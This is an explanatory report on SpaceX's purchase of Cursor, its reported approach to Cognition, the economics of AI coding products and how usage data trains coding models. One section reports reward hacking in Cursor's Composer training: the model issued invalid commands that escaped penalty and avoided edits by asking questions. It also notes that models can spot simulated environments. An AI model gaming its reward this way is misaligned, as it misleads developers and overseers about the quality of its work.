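# SpaceX's reported attempt to buy Cognition after its $60 billion purchase of Cursor

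## The report in brief, and the companies involved

On 19 August 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, had tried to buy Cognition, the software company behind Devin, an AI system that writes code. Scott Wu (2026), Cognition's chief executive, denied the report the same day on the social network X, and Musk backed him in a reply quoted by the share-trading platform Webull. The story drew attention largely because SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, another AI coding product, on 14 August. A second deal would have put two well-known rivals under one owner, which also controls very large AI data centres. The Next Web's *Five days after buying Cursor for $60bn, SpaceX tried to buy Cognition* places the approach after the Cursor purchase. But the five days are the gap between the completion of that purchase and Bloomberg's report,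 so it is unclear when SpaceX approached Cognition, if it did.

### SpaceX, Cursor and Cognition

SpaceX was founded in 2002 and became known for its reusable rockets and Starlink, its satellite internet service. It acquired its AI business much later, announcing on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press described the deal as joining Musk's space and AI ventures ahead of an expected share listing. xAI owned the chatbot Grok and X, formerly Twitter, according to Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026). SpaceX now runs the AI business as SpaceXAI, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX持续瞄准AI编程赛道 据称曾洽谈再收购一家初创公司* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report.

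AI was a small part of the merged company's sales at the start. Asplund's analysis for the research firm Sacra, *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, puts 2025 revenue at $11.4 billion for Starlink, $4.1 billion for the launch business and $3.2 billion for xAI. Only about $500 million of xAI's revenue came from AI products; most of the rest came from X, chiefly through advertising. xAI also brought two large data-centre sites, Colossus and Colossus II in Tennessee and Mississippi, which will hold more than 700,000 graphics processors by Asplund's count. SpaceX trains Grok on such processors and rents capacity to other AI companies. One of them is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with SpaceX. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises* that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $15 billion a year.

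SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market in June 2026. Its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a notice for British retail investors, set out a base offering of $75 billion at $135 a share. The listing valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The listing gave SpaceX publicly traded shares to pay with, and SpaceX paid for Cursor entirely in shares.

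SpaceX was weak at selling AI to businesses. The Next Web reports that the company's AI arm had trailed its rivals in that market and had gone through job cuts and restructuring. Musk had meanwhile told staff that AI revenue would overtake rocket revenue by September. According to The Next Web, SpaceX could reach that target only with enterprise customers. That seems too strong, because if SpaceX counts data-centre rent as AI revenue, Anthropic's payments alone run at more than three times what the launch business earned in 2025. But rent does not give SpaceX a product that companies use every day, such as Cursor or Devin.

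Anysphere, founded in 2022, makes Cursor. According to Asplund, its annualised revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million in about twelve months, by the end of 2024, then to $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 and roughly $4 billion by the time of the sale. Cursor relied on other companies' models as it grew, Anthropic's above all. Anthropic, its most important supplier, became a competitor in February 2025 when it began selling its own coding product.

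Cognition, which says it started in 2024, makes Devin. It also owns Windsurf, a product much like Cursor, which it bought after Google hired away Windsurf's team in July 2025. Mercedes-Benz and GE Aerospace use Devin. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that this commercial progress interested SpaceX as much as the technology did.

### One failing test, fixed two ways

Cursor and Windsurf are AI code editors, programs in which a developer writes code while a model suggests, edits and explains it. Devin is a coding agent that takes a whole task and plans, writes, tests and submits the code itself.

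Suppose an online shop has code that works out delivery dates. Programmers check such code with tests, short programs that run it on a known case and compare its answer with the right one. One test places an order on 28 February 2028 with next-day delivery. The answer should be 29 February, since 2028 is a leap year, but the code returns 1 March, so the test fails.

With an editor, the developer opens the file, highlights the date calculation and asks what is wrong. The model replies that the code counts 28 days in every February and proposes a changed line, which appears next to the old one. The developer reads it, perhaps rewrites part of it, accepts it and runs the test again. If another test breaks, the developer asks about that too. A person decides at every step, and the process may take five minutes.

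With an agent, the developer forwards the failure message and does something else. The agent opens its own copy of the code, runs the test to reproduce the fault, finds the calculation and corrects it. Then it runs the shop's other tests. If one of them, such as a test for invoice due dates, fails because it relied on the old mistake, the agent fixes that too, runs everything again and submits both changes with a note explaining them. The developer then approves the work or sends it back. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) describes a feature that starts Devin when something happens in a team's chat or code-hosting system, so nobody has to forward a message or open a conversation. By December 2026 Cognition was also selling "Bots" with ongoing duties, such as updating an Android app to match its iPhone version.

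The two categories overlap. Verdict, a business news site, calls Cursor a coding agent, and Cognition sells products of both kinds. Still, developers are fairly clearly moving from help inside the editor towards agents that complete whole tasks. Asplund attributes this shift to Anthropic's product and a stronger Claude model, released in November 2025. Cursor responded by declaring an internal emergency and making it a priority to train its own model, for which it needed far more computing capacity.

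### Compute, run-rate revenue and valuation

That capacity, known in the industry as compute, consists of the graphics processors (GPUs), mostly in data centres, that train and run AI models. A coding company pays for compute if it trains a model, and again whenever a customer uses one. Agents increase the cost of use because a single repair like the one above calls on the model many times. Serving customers can cost a company more than they pay. Asplund puts Cursor's gross margin at around minus 20 per cent, which means Cursor spent about $1.20 on serving customers for every dollar they paid.

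Most of the revenue figures in this field are run-rates, meaning current revenue scaled up to a full year, for example by multiplying the latest month by twelve. Cognition's run-rate in September 2026 was roughly $900 million, which corresponds to about $75 million a month. A fast-growing company's run-rate is far higher than its revenue in any past year. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first six months of 2026 was $16.3 billion, as Nolan reported from its share prospectus, while its run-rate at the end of July was about $65 billion. Anthropic would take in that much over a year only if customers kept spending at July's pace.

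A valuation also extrapolates from part of a company to the whole. When investors put just over $2 billion into Cognition that September at a valuation of $48 billion, they bought about 4 per cent of it, and the $48 billion is what the whole company would cost at the same price per share. Dina (2026), in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*, calculated that this valuation was about 53 times run-rate revenue, nearly the same ratio as in May. SpaceX paid about 15 times run-rate revenue for Cursor. The comparison is loose, since a buyer of the whole company also gets control and takes on all of its losses, but it gives an idea of how expensive Cognition would have been.

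### Why coding earns

The leading coding agents are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic said in its funding announcement of 12 February 2026 that Claude Code's revenue run-rate was over $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year, according to VerityNews. *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the run-rate passed $6 billion by the end of March, $10 billion by the end of April and $14 billion in June.

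Nobody publishes a clean total for the AI coding market, but a rough minimum is $18.5 billion in annual revenue at the rates of spring and early summer 2026. That includes Claude Code at $14 billion, Cursor at $4 billion and Cognition at about half a billion, but not Codex or any smaller product. In November 2024, GitHub Copilot, which had pioneered AI code completion three years earlier, had annualized revenue of $400 million, and Cursor had $65 million.

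One reason AI companies focus on coding rather than other office work is probably that buyers can check the result. Code passes its tests or fails them, whereas a marketing plan has no such test. Software labour is also expensive, so a tool that saves some of it can command a high price. Cognition (2026) reports that the bank Citi has given Devin to 14,000 engineers and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30 per cent. This is a seller's account of a satisfied customer, but it shows the size of the budgets that these products draw on. Other office workers bring in much less revenue per head. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports from the prospectus that business users of Claude who do not code average under $75 a month.

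Codex started the year behind, with about $1 billion in annualised revenue in January by Asplund's figures, but then gained users quickly. On 2 June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of whom were not developers. The count reached 20 million in August. By October it was over 40 million for Codex and ChatGPT for Work together, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). These counts are not directly comparable, because in July OpenAI turned the Codex desktop app into the new ChatGPT desktop app, and its later counts include people who use an agent for spreadsheets and reports and may never write code. 虎嗅网 adds that no public figures show how many of the new users have become high-paying business customers.

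Even so, Claude Code's lead was shrinking by the time of the Bloomberg report. The data firm TickerTrends estimated that Claude Code grew by 5.2 per cent and Codex by 20.8 per cent over the four weeks to 10 August. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's business with other companies doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026), which cited Reuters. Anthropic's total revenue rose 45 per cent to $16.8 billion in the same quarter. Mowshowitz (2026) considered this disappointing by Anthropic's own standards in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus.

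SpaceX was trying to enter a market in which the two strongest competitors each already had a leading model and a popular coding product to sell it through. SpaceX had Grok and a great deal of compute. Musk was openly frustrated that its coding product lagged behind theirs, according to techyes' *Spacex is officially buying cursor for 60 billion* (2026).

### Timeline, April to December 2026

- 21 April: SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or else to pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, as told in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026).
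- May: SpaceX published its share prospectus, which revealed the size of Anthropic's payments.
- May: Cognition raised $1 billion at a valuation of $26 billion.
- 12 June: scheduled first day of trading in SpaceX shares on the Nasdaq exchange.
- Mid-June: days after the listing, SpaceX committed itself to buying Cursor and expected to close the deal in the third quarter.
- 14 August: the purchase of Cursor took effect, according to the regulatory filing that Verdict cites.
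- 19 August: Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had also tried to buy Cognition. Wu denied it, and Musk supported the denial.
- 8 September: Cognition announced more than $2 billion of new investment at a valuation of $48 billion.
- 26 October: Anthropic filed publicly for its own share listing.
- 3 December: Cognition announced a further $3 billion and more at a valuation of $78 billion, with run-rate revenue above $1.4 billion.

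## How the use of a coding product becomes training data

When SpaceX announced its right to buy Cursor in April 2026, analysts at the financial-data firm PitchBook (2026) wrote that SpaceX was paying for Cursor's own model, its distribution (an established route to developers) and its "data flywheel". The flywheel is a loop in which the company records how developers use the product, trains a better model on those records, and attracts more developers with the better model. Cursor has published enough about its training to show how this loop works and roughly how much it adds.

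### The records of one request

In the earlier example of an online shop whose delivery dates go wrong in leap years, a developer types "28 Feb 2028 plus one day gives 1 March, fix". This prompt, the first record, leaves out most of what a textbook exercise would specify, and a model trained on many such prompts should get better at working out what developers mean. The product then searches the shop's code and opens four files, only one of which is relevant. The list of files and the location of the fault can teach a model where to look.

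Suppose the product then proposes a line that gives February 29 days whenever the year divides by four. The edit alone doesn't show whether it is any good, but the product can record everything that happens to it afterward. The developer accepts the edit, which is one person's quick judgement. The test passes, which is better evidence, though only about 2028. Two weeks later a colleague replaces the line with a call to a standard date library, because the rule fails in 2100, which is not a leap year. That correction may be the most valuable record, because it pairs a flawed solution with a better one to the same problem and shows that both the acceptance and the passing test overstated the edit's quality.

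Public code contains the finished lines and perhaps the corrections, but only the company running the coding product has the prompts, mistakes and rejected attempts that led to them.

### Imitation, rewards and test tasks

The simplest use of such records is imitation, in which a company picks out sessions that ended well and trains the model to reproduce them step by step. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes rejection fine-tuning, a version in which a model attempts many tasks, the researchers discard the failures, and the model trains on the rest. They applied this to an open model with 72 billion parameters before using reinforcement learning. They judged success with automated tests, so the method works without any developers. A product's records add sessions that satisfied a person, often on code that nobody outside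 the company has seen.

Reinforcement learning also makes use of failures. The model tries something and receives a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the model towards what scored well. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual arrangement, in which a second model is trained to produce the scores. A coding product can do without that second model, because an accepted edit, a passing test or an annoyed reply can serve as the score.

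Records can also supply realistic test tasks. Cursor's internal benchmark, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires 181 changed lines, against 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, but its description is only 390 characters long, against 1,185 or more in public benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that a job reported failure although its second and third attempts had succeeded. The cause is a fault in a build tool, and the logs contain misleading warnings about unrelated problems. Keeping such tasks private also keeps their answers out of models' training data, where the answers to public benchmarks often end up. But since the sessions came from Cursor's own staff, any company with enough engineers could probably build a similar benchmark without owning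 a popular product.

### From accepted edits to a changed model

Cursor Tab predicts a developer's next change in the editor, and the developer accepts the prediction by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Cursor Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. In the simple reward it uses to illustrate the training method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If developers accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also takes account of a suggestion's size.

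The standard way to raise the average reward is a policy gradient method. The "policy" is the model, treated as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In its basic form the method follows this formula:

∇J(θ) = E[ r · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and J(θ) is the average reward. π(a | s) is the probability the model gives action a in situation s, r is the reward that followed, and E means the average over many occasions. ∇ stands for the change in the weights that makes a quantity rise fastest. For each action, the method works out which change in the weights would make that action more likely, multiplies the change by the reward, and averages the results.

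A toy model with a single weight, θ, illustrates this. It shows a suggestion with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and starts at θ = 0, where it shows one half the time. At θ = 0, ∇ log π is 0.5 for showing a suggestion and −0.5 for showing nothing. Over twenty occasions, the model shows ten suggestions, and developers accept four and reject six. The accepted ones contribute 4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.5, the rejected ones contribute 6 × (−0.25) × 0.5 = −0.75, and the ten occasions without a suggestion contribute nothing. The total is 0.75, or 0.0375 per occasion. With a step size of 10, θ rises to 0.375, and the model then shows such suggestions 59 per cent of the time. If developers had accepted only two of the ten, the average would have been −0.0125, and the probability of showing a suggestion would have dropped to 47 per cent.

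The formula holds only for actions that the current model chose. After an update, reactions to the old version no longer give a correct estimate, so the company has to give users the new version and collect new reactions. Each round took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. This need for new reactions is probably the best argument for owning a coding product instead of buying old records, which start to become outdated with the first training step.

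Cursor's new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If developers otherwise worked as before, they accepted almost the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones. This is a useful improvement, but a smaller one than better code would be.

### Cursor's Composer models

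Composer is Cursor's own model for longer tasks. Cursor built Composer 2, the March 2026 version, on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. It trained Kimi further on a large dataset, mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training favours the better ones. Rewards depend on correctness, brevity and coding style, with penalties for behaviour such as leaving its own to-do lists unfinished. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench and 73.7 on a public benchmark of bug fixes in several programming languages. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes these results as comparable to those of the best systems of the time.

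Cursor's Federico Cassano explained in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the training environments must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because a model can sometimes detect a fake one. Cursor's product helped with this in a way that didn't involve customers' data. According to a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer, Cursor was building the training system alongside Cloud Agents, which work on a remote machine instead of the developer's own computer.

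Simulating the developer is much harder than simulating the computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training loop that uses live sessions instead of simulated ones. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from sessions with the current version and turns developers' responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, checks the new version against CursorBench and other tests, and releases it. One round takes about five hours. Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions among its users. Edits survived in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent.

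These gains are modest, and the figures come from the company that sells the product. Small improvements could add up over many rounds, but most of Composer's ability seems to come from the open model underneath and from simulated training, which both depend more on compute than on customers. Live use seems to refine the result.

Progress is slow partly because a single reward at the end of a long session credits or blames every step equally. A session can run to more than 100,000 tokens, and the mistake may be in just one of them. *Cursor Composer 2.5*, by pueding, explains that Composer 2.5 addresses this with short written hints. The training system inserts a hint where the model went wrong, measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and then trains the model to behave the same way without the hint.

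The commercial benefit of a specialised model is clearer than that of the live data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Composer 2.5 in Cursor cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with one of Anthropic's strongest models at its maximum setting. That difference matters a great deal to a company that was losing money on serving its customers.

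### Cognition's SWE models

Cognition has published accounts of its own models, the SWE series. According to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the company began with 32 Nvidia H200 processors and first trained models for narrow tasks. One of these, SWE-grep, finds the relevant parts of a codebase. Cognition says SWE-grep does this as well as the leading models in about a tenth of the time.

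The general coding models came later. TestingCatalog's *Cognition launches SWE-1.5 with 950 tokens per second* reported that SWE-1.5 ran at up to that speed, thirteen times as fast as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Cognition trained SWE-1.6 with far more compute and a revised recipe. Its *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reported that each training step ran six times faster than three months before. The preview scored 51.7 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 tasks from 41 code repositories, up from 40.1 per cent for SWE-1.5. The news site AIgazine reported scores of 56.8 per cent for the best OpenAI model of the time and 53.6 per cent for the best Anthropic model.

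SWE-1.7 followed on 8 July 2026. It started from Kimi K2.7-Code, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-1 Models by Cognition*. Cursor and Cognition have therefore both built recent models on open Chinese ones. This suggests that neither could easily afford to train a comparable model from scratch, which would make a partner with a lot of compute attractive.

Cognition draws on usage data, but the published examples come from in-house use. Its own engineers noticed that SWE-1.6 spent too long thinking and rechecking. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) describes another example, a bug finder called SWE-check. Cognition set the tool's penalty for slow answers based on how long in-house users stayed with it before switching to something else. The company trained for ability first and added this penalty afterwards, because training for both at once had produced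 quick but shallow answers.

This falls short of Cursor's loop, which can update the model from customers' reactions several times a day. If SpaceX did want Cognition for its usage data, the published evidence suggests it would have been buying data to build such a loop more than a working loop.

### Accepted is not the same as correct

Acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source reconstruction of the Tab loop, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. A good suggestion can therefore count as rejected because the developer answered the phone. Developers also accept poor suggestions, either because they don't read them or because fixing them is quicker than starting from scratch. Tests are also noisy, because some pass or fail at random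 on the same code.

Companies try to find measures that better reflect lasting value. GitHub's *The road to better completions* leads with a 20 per cent rise, under a new Copilot model, in characters that developers accepted and then kept, and also reports a 12 per cent rise in the acceptance rate. GitHub also uses language models to remove ambiguous examples before training. Cursor tracks whether edits persist, but still needs large batches of data before any improvement shows.

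More data will average out random noise, but not a flaw in the reward. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that nobody intended, a problem known as reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe an example from Composer. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. A discarded session carried no penalty, so training favoured invalid commands on tasks that the model was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

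The other example involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it was not penalized for asking a question instead of making a risky edit. The toy reward above works the same way, since showing nothing earns 0, which is better than a negative expected reward for a suggestion. Composer asked more questions and edited less until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

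Jackson and colleagues argue that live training partly corrects itself, because real developers with work to finish will complain when a model cheats, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score. This seems right for faults that developers notice, but it doesn't help with the leap-year line, which the developer accepted and which passed the test. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, so a fault that surfaces months later has no effect on the reward. A model trained this way could well get better at writing code that looks right to a busy person.

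Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the developer judges a complete result. By that reasoning, one verdict on a finished job by an agent such as Devin would be more useful for training than one press of the Tab key.

### Whose code stays out of training

Much of the code that passes through these products should never be used for training if the companies keep to their terms. In its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor promises not to train on customer data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on. Its agreements also bar outside model providers from training on this data, and from storing it unless it triggers an abuse detector. When the setting is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them.

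The version dated 3 September 2026 keeps both rules. It was the latest on record in *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms and last captured the page on 21 October. Cursor's separate privacy policy of 11 October, as quoted by ConductAtlas, rules out training on users' inputs and the model's suggestions except in listed cases, including when the user explicitly agrees. Cursor presumably treats switching Privacy Mode off as that agreement.

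Business customers' use of Cursor mostly does not become training data. Their contracts with Cursor govern their data, and *Cursor*, guidance from the British environment department Defra, notes that business accounts have Privacy Mode on by default, while users of the free and Pro plans choose for themselves. Microsoft's GitHub has a similar policy. Since 24 April 2026 it has trained on the Copilot sessions of individual users who do not opt out, but *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts the business plans. So the large companies that make a coding product commercially valuable contribute least to its training data. Neither of Cursor's posts on live training gives the share of sessions that Cursor may use, so it is hard to judge how much its training benefits from customers' use.

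The written terms have changed little since SpaceX took over. Cursor (2026) announced the closing on 14 August, promising more compute and cheaper models, but did not mention data terms. According to ConductAtlas, Cursor had added SpaceXAI a month earlier to the list of providers whose retention rules users should consult, and had removed the names of three companies that run models on its behalf. By 29 August it had deleted two sentences about how it stores embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a customer's code that make the code searchable. In September it added Meta to the list of providers.

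The change of owner matters more than these edits because it alters what the old wording covers. Cursor's privacy policy lets it share personal data with affiliates, including any entity that controls it. ConductAtlas had captured that clause in May, and it now covers SpaceX. In its Slack app directory entry, Cursor promised never to use data for "third-party training", even with Privacy Mode off. The entry still lists xAI among several model suppliers, but SpaceX is no longer a third party. Cursor also reserves the right to train "our models", and it is unclear whether that includes Grok.

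On 17 August Cursor began to roll out Origin, a service that hosts customers' code. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Origin was on by default for paying users and that Cursor had published no data terms for it. A hosting service stores code reviews and later corrections, which show how good the code that users accepted turned out to be.

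Before the takeover closed, Cursor's engineers also discovered a potential problem while the company was developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that SpaceX introduced in August. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes the inquiry that followed. The fact that staff investigated shows that they took the possibility seriously, but it does not establish that any data reached SpaceX.

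Rival model makers are also worried, because Cursor's servers handle their models' outputs even when developers pay those companies directly. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would withdraw its models, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It reversed that decision on 2 December, two days after Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor had become Grok Build. The new agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

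## April to August 2026: how SpaceX came to own Cursor

Cursor had long been vulnerable to a threat like OpenAI's to withdraw its models. Developers could choose between several companies' models inside Cursor, and the market research firm ABI Research lists that choice among the features that set the product apart. But offering it meant that Cursor bought its most important input from companies that wanted its customers.

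### Why Cursor wanted a partner

Anthropic was both Cursor's main supplier and its competitor, so it earned money whichever company's product a developer chose. Cursor's prices suggest how much pressure it was under. In mid-2025 it switched its $20-a-month Pro plan from counting requests to charging for usage at API rates, the prices that model makers charge other software companies. According to a summary on the jobs site Simplify, $20 then bought roughly 225 requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4, or about nine cents each. Some subscribers ran out after a few prompts, and Cursor's chief executive apologised and offered refunds for surprise charges.

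If Cursor paid those rates itself, it kept nothing from a subscriber who used the whole allowance. Anthropic presumably runs its own model for less than it charges others. If its cost were half the list price, it could give its own subscribers 450 such requests for $20 and still break even. Cursor was already losing money, and could match that only by losing more. If Asplund's estimated gross margin of minus 20 per cent still applied at a run-rate of $4 billion, Cursor spent $800 million a year more on serving customers than they paid, before salaries or training. Fortune (2026), citing SpaceX's prospectus, reported that Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its fiscal year.

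The market research firm IDC (2026) argued that with a good enough model of its own, Cursor would depend less on a few suppliers and have more control over its margins. Cursor could also improve its product on its own schedule instead of waiting for its competitors' next releases. Its Composer models were a start, but going further required far more compute.

Cursor could pay for it by raising money from investors. It had raised $2.3 billion in November 2025 at a valuation of $29.3 billion, according to ABI Research. In April 2026 it was reportedly hours from closing another $2 billion round, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026). The reported valuation was more than $50 billion. But $2 billion is a small sum in this business, where SpaceX's AI segment alone spent $12.7 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025.

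SpaceX had roughly the opposite problem. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) says success in agentic coding requires compute, models and distribution. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have all three. SpaceX had the compute and a model, but developers were abandoning the model. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, xAI's traffic fell from a peak of nearly 6 trillion tokens a week in autumn 2025 to 0.6 trillion by April 2026. But the number of people using Grok's AI features each month rose from 89 million in December to 117 million in March, by SpaceX's own count, so the loss was mainly among developers, the users Cursor had.

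### The April agreements

The companies announced their partnership on 21 April. Index.vn's summary of the later merger agreement dates the option to 19 April and calls it exclusive, which presumably kept Cursor from selling itself to anyone else while the option lasted. In a post on X reproduced by Pulse 2.0 (2026), SpaceX described the partnership as combining Cursor's product and "distribution to expert software engineers" with a training supercomputer equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 processors.

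SpaceX and Cursor signed two contracts, a compute agreement and an option agreement. The main terms are in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised share prospectus of 1 June. Under the compute agreement, SpaceX gave Cursor capacity in its data centres. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Business Insider had reported a week before the announcement that Cursor would get tens of thousands of GPUs to train Composer 2.5. Fifty thousand H100s, for example, would be only 5 per cent of the capacity SpaceX advertised, but a very large amount of compute for a company of Cursor's size.

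Cursor contributed its knowledge of coding. The companies agreed to work together on improving existing models, including Grok, and perhaps to develop new, jointly owned models for coding and office work. SpaceX also expected access to "developer interaction data", its term for prompts, the rounds of revision that follow them, and decisions about how to structure software. It told investors that these data would improve Grok's training, though it did not yet own Cursor, whose privacy terms put much of the material off limits. The other benefits SpaceX named were steady demand for its compute and a way to put its models in front of developers at work.

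The option agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to ABI Research, SpaceX had 30 days after its stock-market listing to use that right. If SpaceX ended the agreement, it would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee" under the compute agreement. It would owe the same fees if Cursor ended the agreement because SpaceX had seriously breached it and failed to fix the breach after notice. These fees add up to the $10 billion that SpaceX had described in the April announcement as payment for the companies' work together.

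The larger fee looks odd because SpaceX was the one supplying compute under the contract. The fee was probably for Cursor's work on SpaceX's models. Payment was probably delayed until it was clear whether SpaceX would buy Cursor, because a buyer has little reason to pay a company it is about to own.

These terms were much better for Cursor than the funding round, in which investors would have paid $2 billion for roughly 4 per cent of the company. If SpaceX decided not to buy Cursor, Cursor would receive $10 billion and give up no shares, after months of training on SpaceX's processors. Cursor's main risk was that customers and suppliers would start treating it as part of SpaceX before it was, and would not come back if the deal failed.

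### When buying beat walking away

The holder of an ordinary call option pays a premium at the start and never gets it back, so the premium doesn't affect the later decision to buy. The holder buys only if the asset is worth more than the agreed price. Tunguz read the Cursor deal as a call option, but one in which SpaceX owed the $10 billion only if it did not buy.

Buying Cursor would cost SpaceX $60 billion, while walking away would cost it $10 billion, so buying is better if owning Cursor is worth more than $50 billion to SpaceX.

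| Value of Cursor to SpaceX ($bn) | Result of buying ($bn) | Result of walking away ($bn) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −20 | −10 | Walk away |
| 50 | −10 | −10 | Either |
| 55 | −5 | −10 | Buy |
| 60 | 0 | −10 | Buy |
| 80 | +20 | −10 | Buy |

If Cursor were worth between $50 billion and $60 billion, SpaceX would lose less by buying it for $60 billion than by paying the fees it would owe for not buying. The decision to buy in June is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX thought Cursor was worth $60 billion. It suggests only that SpaceX valued Cursor above about $50 billion, which is close to what private investors had reportedly been ready to pay.

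The option was still better for SpaceX than a firm commitment in April would have been. Suppose SpaceX thought then that Cursor was equally likely to turn out to be worth $40 billion, $60 billion or $90 billion. A firm commitment to pay $60 billion would lose $20 billion, break even or gain $30 billion, for an average gain of $3.3 billion. With the option, SpaceX would walk away in the worst case and lose $10 billion instead of $20 billion, which raises the average gain to $6.7 billion. These values are invented, but the option is better whenever there is a real chance that Cursor is worth less than $50 billion.

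The $50 billion threshold assumes, among other things, that SpaceX gets nothing for the $10 billion that it would not also get by buying Cursor. This looks about right for work already done, but if walking away left SpaceX with, say, a $3 billion interest in jointly owned models, the threshold would rise to $53 billion, since V already includes those models. V must also be net of Cursor's losses, the cost of combining the companies, and the loss of any customers or suppliers who leave because of the new owner.

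Another assumption is that SpaceX could not have walked away and bought Cursor later for less. If it had expected Cursor's price to fall to $30 billion within a year, it could have paid the $10 billion in fees, waited, and bought the company for $40 billion in total. That was a poor bet because Cursor's revenue was growing so fast, and especially because the fees would have given Cursor more money to spend and every other bidder could have returned.

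### What payment in shares changed

The calculation also assumes that $60 billion of SpaceX shares cost $60 billion, which is true only if the market prices them correctly. A company should be much readier to buy things with its shares if it thinks they are overpriced. If SpaceX's directors believed that a dollar's worth of their stock was really worth 80 cents, they would put the real cost to existing shareholders at $48 billion, and buying would pay once Cursor was worth more than $38 billion. If they believed it was really worth $1.20, the cost would be $72 billion and the threshold $62 billion.

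A smaller effect is that Cursor's owners become part-owners of SpaceX, so they share in any loss on the deal. At the listing valuation they would hold about 3.3 per cent of the combined company. If SpaceX overpaid by $10 billion, they would bear about $0.3 billion of that, which lowers the threshold from $50 billion to about $49.7 billion.

Cash probably mattered more than this. Walking away after the listing would have cost SpaceX $10 billion in cash fees, while completing the purchase took only shares. Before the listing, it could have paid the fees in shares too. SpaceX held $15.9 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of March and had spent $10.1 billion on capital investment in the previous three months. The listing raised much more, but SpaceX had to repay a $20 billion bridge loan from the proceeds.

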